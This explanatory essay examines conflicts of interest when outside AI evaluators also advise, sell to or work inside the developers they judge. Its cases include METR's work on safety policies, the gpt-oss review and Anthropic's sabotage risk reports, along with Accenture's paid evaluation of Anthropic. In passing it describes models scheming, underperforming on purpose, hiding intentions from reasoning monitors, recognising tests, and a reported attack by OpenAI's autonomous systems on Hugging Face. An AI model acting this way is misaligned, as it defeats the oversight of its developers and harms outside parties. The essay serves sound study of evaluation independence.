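# Conflicts of interest when AI evaluators also advise the developers they evaluate

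## Who evaluates AI developers, and when roles conflict

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For example, they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could work against its own developer's instructions. Outside organisations, called *evaluators*, also test developers' models or review their claims about the models' safety. Governments and the public rely on evaluators because few people can examine an unreleased model and developers have a financial interest in a good result.

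Many evaluators have other dealings with the companies they judge. Some advise on safety policy, some sell services, and anyone who wants to test a closed model before its release needs the developer's permission. An evaluator has a *dual role* when it judges a developer while also advising it, selling to it or working for it in some other capacity. The other work may bias the evaluator's judgement, but this is hard to establish and may depend on the kind of tie.

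### Kinds of evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. An evaluator who wants to start testing a closed model before its release needs an agreement with the company.

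Apollo Research is a specialist company best known for testing whether models *scheme*, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for its owners but also has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Alongside its research and evaluations, it set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents.

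Consultancies now evaluate developers too. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Governments also run their own testing bodies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names two that the company works with, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christina Knight, a former adviser at CAISI's predecessor, told Lawfare that developers and universities already do good safety research but that large general-purpose models need more of it, which was part of the case for a government body.

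The categories of evaluator overlap. METR, a nonprofit, receives funding from the AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, so the same test may involve both a nonprofit and a government.

### Kinds of evaluation work

A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model before its public release. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model and let them use their own methods. Teams working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safety measures, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, which can contain signs of deliberate underperformance that don't appear in the reply. OpenAI separately asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios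 and score how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice.

Sometimes the evaluator reviews the developer's tests instead of testing the model itself. OpenAI arranged this kind of review before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. A malicious user might train the model further to make it seriously dangerous in biology or cyberattacks, so OpenAI ran that training itself to see how dangerous the model could become. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so the company shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure to adopt some of them and recorded its reasons for declining others. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its part in October 2025.

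Methodology review of this sort is partly advice. The reviewers improved the experiment, and OpenAI then cited their involvement as confirmation of its claims. Both uses are reasonable, but they conflict because the more of a reviewer's suggestions the company adopts, the more the reviewer is confirming their own work.

An evaluator may also review a *risk report*, in which a developer makes its own case about how dangerous its models are. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and has reviewed several of the company's risk reports since. In these reviews the evaluator assesses an argument, so it has to check whether the stated evidence is sound and what evidence the developer left out.

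The newest form is *embedded assessment*, in which outside staff work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team aims to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week, on-site review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours like deception and manipulation. Apollo had already done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, so some of what it sees inside the company will bear on methods it has helped to study.

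### Why the early tests were not audits

Outsiders have often read more into this work than the evaluators intended. In the first and best documented case, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, before releasing the model in March 2023. The team looked for what OpenAI called power-seeking abilities. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interviewer asked how the team would decide that a model was too dangerous and tell a developer "No, you can't release this." The reply was that the team was still working this out, and that it currently drew the line at a model that could plausibly copy itself and keep running without human help, if no one resisted. Readers understandably came away thinking that someone outside the company could already block a release.

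In 2024 METR published a clarification after what it called "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor. It wrote that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its work with the companies consisted of informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. Under its non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release.

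The team also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. On this point, METR quoted OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on particular tasks, so they may have missed abilities that ordinary prompting did not reveal. They also had no access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Weakness in those areas had helped limit the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model and letting the testers do their own fine-tuning.

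The developer disclosed the limits in its own document from the start, but the misunderstanding spread anyway. This matters because people expect an auditor to be independent. A research collaborator can be friendly with the company and bound to secrecy without misleading anyone, but once the public takes the collaborator for an auditor, those ties look like a conflict of interest.

### Conflict of interest and independence

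Medicine and accountancy have spent decades on this problem, and their definitions apply well to AI evaluation. In a 2009 book from the National Academies, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For an evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. Secondary interests include income, future access, reputation and friendship, none of which is disreputable. Because this definition is about risk, an evaluator can have a conflict and still get everything right, and pointing out the conflict does not accuse anyone of bias.

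The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) describes two ways a conflict can arise. An accountant may work on the same matter for parties whose interests clash, or may have a personal interest that clashes with the client's. An AI evaluator can face both, but its situation is more complicated because the people who most need an honest report are usually members of the public, who have signed no contract and may not know an evaluation took place.

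IESBA also distinguishes two kinds of independence. *Independence of mind*, or independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. *Independence in appearance* means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that this judgement had been compromised. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer but reports honestly has only independence of mind, while one who has no visible ties but privately hopes for a job there has only independence in appearance. Most rules about conflicts deal with visible ties because outsiders can observe those but have to guess at an evaluator's state of mind.

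In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR disclosed some of the judgement calls it had made while assessing developers. It had sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment, and it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A careful author would leave out a weak and marginal criticism, but so would an evaluator anxious to keep a developer's goodwill. Readers cannot tell from the finished text which reason applied, and they know to ask only because METR volunteered the information.

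The third-party test also has a practical weakness here, because it relies on an imagined outsider who knows the relevant facts, and some of those facts may be confidential. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, for example, the confidential information includes the contract's own terms.

### Five threats to an evaluator's judgement

IESBA sorts the pressures on an accountant into five threats. Each has a counterpart in AI evaluation, and the examples below are invented.

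- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest sways the judgement. A lead tester is considering a job offer from the developer while writing up the results.
- *Self-review*: someone fails to judge earlier work properly because they, or their colleagues, did it. A firm helps to draft a developer's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a year later rates how well the policy works.
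- *Advocacy*: someone promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An evaluator praises a developer's testing programme to lawmakers and then finds a hole in it.
- *Familiarity*: a long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic or too accepting. After months among the developer's engineers, an embedded evaluator accepts an explanation that a newcomer would have checked.
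- *Intimidation*: real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. An evaluator softens a finding for fear that the developer will withhold its next model.

These threats tend to occur together. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluation field, illustrates this with a parable in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluation group, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a lukewarm report would lose him both the job and any future evaluations. He faces self-interest, familiarity and intimidation threats even though he no longer owns any shares. The story is a caricature and is not evidence of how real evaluators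 behave, but it shows why a rule against shareholding alone would miss many conflicts of interest.

Accountants must respond to a serious threat by removing its cause, applying a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or declining the work. A common safeguard is to have a knowledgeable and impartial colleague check the result. For some ties, no safeguard is enough. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that auditors may not hold any financial interest in a client. In the guide's example of self-review, which would be familiar to an AI evaluator, an audit firm examines a manufacturer's overseas payments after the firm's own advisory arm consulted on the expansion plan behind them. However, IESBA's rules bind accountants, and testing an AI model does not bring an organisation under them.

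### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Confidence in that arrangement fell sharply in the summer of 2026, after news broke that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not assess. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

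In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company with deep access to its systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September with a promise of access like an employee's. Evaluators welcomed the offers but wanted details. They said the terms would decide whether they became independent watchdogs or vendors working on the companies' conditions, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Within days, a group of evaluators published an open letter asking developers, among other things, to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the organisations behind the letter were themselves closely tied to the industry and its donors.

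By the end of the month, the dispute had reached a general audience. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) described the companies' expanding work with evaluators alongside doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. These two doubts reinforce each other. In a field with settled methods, a biased examiner has little room to skew a result, because someone else can run the same test and get a different number. Evaluators of AI models still have to decide for themselves how hard to push a model, which odd results to investigate, and how much to infer from a clean one, and a tie to the developer could bias any of those choices without leaving evidence.

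Meanwhile, lawmakers were preparing to rely on the same small group of organisations. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

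In October, after signing a White House accord that included a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators, Anthropic gave a METR team nearly the same access as an employee (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Several safety researchers thought the terms were much narrower than Altman had promised.

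A recent METR report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development led some in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR prototyped the approach on which many developers built their safety policies, later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and now works inside both companies.

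## Advising a developer and then judging its work

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer that its test for biological risk is too easy and proposes a harder one. The developer adopts the harder test, runs it on its next model and announces a low score. A year later, the developer asks the same evaluator to review a risk report that relies on that score. If the test has a flaw, the evaluator has to report that its own advice was bad. This self-review can happen without payment or bad faith.

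An evaluator that advised a developer may not want to admit that its advice was mistaken. It may also fail to notice the mistake, and this problem may matter just as much. People who overlook a flaw when they design a test are likely to overlook it again when they review the results, because they bring the same assumptions to both jobs. An honest evaluator can resist the urge to protect its reputation and still miss the flaw both times.

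Having advised a developer can also bias an evaluator against it. Developers usually take some advice and decline the rest, and an adviser has a reason to judge harshly the decisions that went against its advice. So criticism from a former adviser is not, on its own, good evidence that self-review has done no harm. Criticism of something the developer did on the evaluator's recommendation would be better evidence.

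### METR and the companies' safety policies

The longest-running case began in September 2023, when METR was still ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It announced that it had been "consulting with several parties" on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), an early name for frontier safety policies. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP was meant to state when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable without better protections. METR thought that wide adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

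Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its commitments were in the spirit of the framework that ARC Evals and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, were developing. Most major developers have since adopted such policies, according to METR's *Careers* page.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, says that METR continued to help AI companies develop their policies, and it lists more such advice among METR's possible projects for 2026. During the same three months, METR finished reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.

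METR proposed the framework behind Anthropic's policy and then reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote to prepare for the policy's requirements. The policy committed Anthropic to making a written case about the risks of misaligned models once its models passed a certain capability threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. METR's *Updates* page lists four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between March and November 2026.

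This conflict is real but fairly indirect. In a review, METR checks whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claims about particular models. METR did not produce most of that evidence, and it can call an argument weak without criticizing RSPs. The conflict would matter more if RSPs were themselves a mistaken approach, for instance because the thresholds take effect too late or because companies should not write their own rules. Reviewers of a single risk report take the approach for granted, so they are unlikely to uncover such a fault. METR is also badly placed to raise it, although it warned from the start that voluntary policies would fall short.

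Some early critics had a related worry about the name. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published discussion, one participant wished that ARC had called them just "scaling policies" and had offered to advise on which ones would be responsible. Calling a policy responsible before anyone has examined it assumes the conclusion that an evaluator is supposed to reach later.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which parts of a company's policy came from METR. METR sorts sensitive information, including information about its relationships with labs and its policy work, into six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). Some of that work is public, but without a full record of who recommended what, readers can't check whether a review is lenient toward METR's own suggestions.

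### The gpt-oss recommendations

The case of OpenAI's gpt-oss is much better documented, because the company and the reviewer each published an account. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on the experiment in which OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, and marked six of them as highly urgent.

OpenAI set narrow limits on what reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to improve how the company drew out the model's dangerous abilities, or add tests. It also had to bear on catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it.

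Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a faulty laboratory procedure and must work out how to fix it. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. METR reasoned that the ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" capability under its safety policy. It asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that more closely resembled the test.

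In response to urgent recommendations, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on biology procedures into which o3 had inserted deliberate errors. The company also stated what computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have, and reported how often the model failed a task because it refused rather than because it lacked the ability.

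By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own breakdown comes to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safety measures | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |

The missing recommendation is probably METR's request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists clarifying the criteria among the recommendations the company had implemented, but METR classed the request as only partially addressed.

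OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations, without saying which of its outside reviewers had made them:

- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and count the best. The company had tried this on some tests and expected little more from rerunning the rest.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, since no other test gave the same signal.
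- OpenAI also declined to compare how often open and closed models refuse requests. Its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so the company thought the comparison would show little.

METR was clearly willing to press OpenAI on advice the company had not taken, but it looks a little more generous in judging the advice OpenAI did take. METR had asked for graphs showing how scores on both the biology and hacking tests improve when a model uses more computing power to answer. It noted that OpenAI had provided them for one test, yet it counted the recommendation as implemented. That may have been enough for METR's purposes, but a reviewer with no stake in the request might have called it partly implemented.

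OpenAI wrote that it had engaged outside experts to "independently review and validate" its method. "Independently review" describes METR's role more accurately than "validate" does. OpenAI concluded that even the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss fell short of High capability in biology, partly because it scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, a test METR had helped to improve. METR's help probably made the result more reliable, but someone else would have to provide a fresh check of it.

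### Revising a risk report and its review together

METR advised Anthropic on its pilot report while also judging it. A few METR staff had commented informally on early drafts, as individuals, before the official review began on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic then shared a full draft, and METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model that has learned to keep such intentions out of its reasoning is much harder to monitor.

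Anthropic first answered that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It then rewrote parts of its report.

The review changed too, from six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version to three significant and nine minor in the published one. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but the difference between the totals doesn't show how many, because METR also added some issues along the way. METR gave the earlier totals in a footnote but did not list the issues it had removed, so readers could not tell how good the report had been before METR improved it. That would have been useful to know, since one purpose of the pilot was to discover what goes wrong when a company prepares such a case.

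Some of METR's advice went beyond the text, including a proposal that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the work with METR and an internal review team had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and had supported training changes meant to keep the models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor. When METR reviews later models, it will partly be judging the results of a change it recommended.

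Anthropic also influenced METR's review. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring on METR's own collection of examples of model misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided against the test because the examples were too unlike the behaviour Anthropic was looking for. That decision may well have been right, but the people under review helped to make it.

In 2026, METR changed its procedure and reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, twice, first as submitted in February and again after Anthropic revised it in March. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended reading the one on the original text. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists everything in the first review that is missing from the second, including two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that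 a central argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when they might also arise at other stages of training. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report.

Publishing both versions lets readers see what the company wrote before the reviewer helped, though the reviewer is still judging its own work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows why this matters. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and had reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and it drafted a more accurate sentence. It then removed the issue from an updated review, which it prepared on the assumption that Anthropic would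 make the correction.

METR had thus supplied a correction and cleared the point before the company published it. This did little harm, because METR (2026) again directed readers to the original review and promised another review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinions. Someone who read only the updated review could still learn of the miscount, but less easily, because its summary raises no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence and the details are in a footnote and an appendix.

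### Comments, yardsticks and paid consulting

Commenting on a draft creates the mildest conflict. The developer remains the author, and the reviewer's first objections are already in writing, so publishing them solves much of the problem. The conflict grows over many rounds of comments, because the reviewer gradually becomes something like a co-author.

Designing a policy, threshold or test that people will later use to judge a developer is more serious than commenting on a draft. A comment affects a single document, whereas a flawed policy, threshold or test affects every result judged by it, at every company that adopts it. Readers also have no uncorrected version to compare it with. When an evaluator accepts a reassuring result, it is also accepting that its own design was good enough. METR's work on RSPs is an example, as is, on a much smaller scale, its work on ProtocolQA. METR also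 contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence and transparency of outside evaluators, and so helped to write rules that others may use to judge METR.

The strongest conflict arises when a developer pays an evaluator to design something that the evaluator later assesses. The evaluator is then judging its own design and has a financial interest as well. If it admits that its recommendation was a mistake, it embarrasses both itself and the client, and it may lose the next contract. Accounting rules limit the consulting that firms can do for companies they audit, partly for this reason.

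METR avoids this conflict because it takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research does charge, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. An evaluator that charges for a test is not reviewing its own work if it had no part in designing what it tests. But a rule against outcome-dependent payment would not stop a firm from assessing its own advice, and none of Apollo's four published conflict rules covers that situation.

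Payment makes self-review worse, but an evaluator isn't independent of its own ideas just because it is unpaid. Of the three cases here, all unpaid, METR's part in the safety policies deserves the most attention because so many companies have adopted the approach.

### Do evaluations mainly serve the companies?

In 2026, a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) attacked evaluators much more broadly, arguing that their main problem is that their work helps AI companies more than it helps the public, whatever the quality of a particular review.

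The campaigner argued that evaluations reduce danger only if someone has to act on a bad result, and claimed that no law required this. As far as the campaigner knew, no company had ever had to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. The campaigner also argued that evaluation groups were using money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

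The campaigner also thought that evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is, so companies should have to prove that their research is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let development go on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

Finally, the campaigner argued that evaluators give companies credibility they haven't earned. Evaluators often test models for free and present the developers as partners, and the public may take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgently wrong. The campaigner cited METR's account of RSPs, which described them as a first step labs could take themselves, not as something designed for policymakers.

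Others in the debate pointed out that relevant laws exist. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks, and California, New York and South Korea have also passed AI laws. One defender believed that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. Several others said that somebody has to develop the tests first, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. The defender compared this to American drug regulation. In 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry, the government began requiring manufacturers to prove that drugs were both safe and effective.

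Some replies were more sympathetic to the campaigner. One person argued that even accurate reassurance can mislead, because a non-specialist may stop worrying about next year's models when an evaluator says that today's can't yet cause some catastrophe. Another agreed that something seemed wrong in the relationship between evaluators and companies, but thought the campaigner had not explained how it made useful regulation less likely.

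The claim that there are no laws was too strong. The campaigner's point about consequences is stronger, since a duty to carry out an evaluation is different from a duty to stop when the results are bad, and nobody in the exchange named a model that an outside evaluation had stopped. The argument about the burden of proof fits tests that search for dangerous abilities, but in a risk report the developer has to make the case and the evaluator looks for flaws in it.

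Of the criticisms made of evaluators, the charge that they lend developers credibility is the most closely tied to self-review. An evaluator's advice can make a company safer and also make it look safer. If it improves the company's apparent safety more than its actual safety, the public loses out, and the people who gave the advice are poorly placed to notice.

### The case for giving advice

The same cases also provide the best argument for advising developers. OpenAI could not take gpt-oss back after releasing it, so if METR had saved its concerns about ProtocolQA for a report after the release, the correction would have come too late to affect the decision. At Anthropic, METR's questions exposed a mistake in the company's understanding of how it had trained a model that people were already using. METR staff have also stress-tested both companies' internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.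 An evaluator who held back faults like these until the final report might look more independent but would do less good.

Expertise is scarce too. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI relied on METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Reviewers must understand how a company trains its models and how someone might misuse them, and they must be able to see confidential material. Some people who don't consider METR independent have admitted that they can't think of a better-placed organisation. Disqualifying everyone who had ever advised a developer would exclude much of the field's experience.

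These are arguments for giving advice, but someone else could still write the later review. If one organisation has to do both, it can put its first judgement on the record before the developer makes changes, as METR began doing in 2026. If the evaluator helped design the safety policy or test under review, there may be no such first judgement to publish, and a separate reviewer would be a better safeguard.

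## Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that has never advised a developer may still have a financial reason to please it, which accountants would call a self-interest threat. The seriousness of the threat depends less on the fee for one evaluation than on everything the evaluator could lose by displeasing the developer, including later contracts and other business. Evaluators that refuse fees need other funding, and some of their donors have invested in AI companies.

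### Fees and future business

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It either pays for the work directly or covers the cost of using its models, and it says that no payment depends on the results. Apollo Research applies the same rule to the fees it charges.

The rule prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and hire someone else next time. Developers release new models often and choose who tests them before release, so an evaluator may be thinking about the next contract while writing a report.

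A simple calculation shows when this would tempt an evaluator who cared only about money. Softening a finding pays when

d × V > p × L

- d is the fall in the chance of keeping the client after an adverse report.
- V is the value of the future relationship with the client.
- p is the chance that someone exposes the softening.
- L is what the evaluator would lose if that happened.

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer, and an adverse report would cut the chance of keeping that client by 20 percentage points, so d is 0.2. The chance of exposure is 0.1, and exposure would cost the evaluator $50 million in lost work and reputation. The evaluator values later income less, counting each year's fee at 0.9 times the previous year's. In millions of dollars, the fees from next year onward are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of $9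 million.

Under these assumptions, softening the report gains the evaluator $1.8 million on average and costs it $5 million, so even a selfish evaluator should be honest. If the developer also gives the evaluator $20 million a year in other business, a selfish evaluator does better by softening the report.

| Invented example | Evaluation fee only | Fee plus other business |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from the developer | $1m | $21m |
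| Value of the future relationship (V) | $9m | $189m |
| Expected gain from softening (d × V) | $1.8m | $37.8m |
| Expected loss from exposure (p × L) | $5m | $5m |

With these numbers, an evaluator stands to gain from softening its evaluation once the developer is worth more than about $2.8 million a year to it. If the developer is worth $21 million a year, exposure would have to cost the evaluator $378 million, rather than $50 million, to remove that incentive. Readers therefore can't learn much about an evaluator's incentives from the evaluation fee alone and also need to know what other business it does with the developer.

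The calculation leaves out a lot, most obviously professional integrity. Many evaluators would not soften a finding for any sum, and some took up the work because they fear what AI might do. The calculation also assumes that evaluators soften findings deliberately, but those who depend on a client may give it the benefit of the doubt without noticing. This bias is harder to expose than deliberate softening because nobody has hidden anything.

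Some of the factors this calculation omits make honest reporting more likely. A firm with many clients may lose more in a scandal than a small one, so L may grow along with V. A developer may also prefer a tough evaluator, because it wants to find its own mistakes or because praise from a lenient evaluator wouldn't convince others. In that case, an adverse report would make the evaluator more likely to keep the client. The calculation can therefore help to compare funding arrangements, but it isn't evidence that any evaluator has softened a report.

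### Donations and free use of models

METR accepts no compensation for its model evaluations, risk assessments or reviews of developers' reports. Its donors include foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED.

METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, who often own valuable shares in those companies. Without this rule, METR could come to rely on donations from the staff of a company it was evaluating, even if the company itself had never paid it.

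METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. OpenAI counts free or subsidised model use as compensation, but METR does not.

METR's description is fair when it uses the tokens to test the supplier's own model, because free access for an inspection isn't payment. However, METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise. It calls the quantity "significant" but doesn't give a value. If the tokens are worth a small part of METR's budget, they hardly matter, but if replacing them would cost millions of dollars a year, they would resemble a fee.

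When an evaluator refuses payment, donors end up paying for work that helps some of the world's richest companies improve their products. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models, accepts payment instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* explains that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not accidentally subsidise its partners. It puts any profit into its public research. Epoch's approach is fairer to donors, while METR's gives a developer less power over the evaluator. METR's approach seems better for judging whether a model is dangerous, provided that METR can keep finding donors.

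### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that staff from the consultancy would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards.

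Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation As Safety* (2026) adds the two sums. The total is their expected spending on staff, tools and whatever else the work requires, not Accenture's fee.

Accenture was already an important business partner of Anthropic. According to Anthropic, under a December 2025 deal the companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new AI services for clients. Stanciuc reported that Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code by September 2026.

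Accenture therefore buys Claude for its own staff, helps other businesses adopt it, and is paid by Anthropic to judge whether Claude is safe. The total value of this business to Accenture isn't public, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the calculation above. The evaluation fee may be a small part of the total.

The deal also creates a conflict that the calculation leaves out. Accenture has trained its own people to sell and install Claude, the product it is judging, and it earns more when clients trust that product. If Accenture reported a serious fault in Claude, clients who read the report might delay or cancel projects built on Claude. Accenture could then lose money even if Anthropic thanked it and renewed the contract.

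Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc, the company said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, but that neither existed yet. It also stressed that using outside evaluators did not reduce its responsibility for its models' safety.

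Anthropic chose Accenture for its experience in helping businesses and governments in many industries to use AI, and expects the firm to bring that knowledge to the evaluations. This could be valuable, because a consultant who has watched a bank connect Claude to its internal systems may think of failures that a researcher would miss.

Stanciuc's article pointed out that Anthropic's decision was in tension with its stated preference, and that Accenture already used Claude. The evaluators' open letter on independence came out the same day as the agreement.

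Anthropic's defence answers only one of these objections. The lack of other funding explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but not why it pays a firm with so much other Claude business. The firm's experience is a better reason for choosing it, though that experience comes from the same work that creates the conflict. The experience is also more relevant to how Claude behaves in a client's office than to whether a model in training might try to deceive Anthropic's researchers, which is one of the main things embedded evaluators are supposed to investigate.

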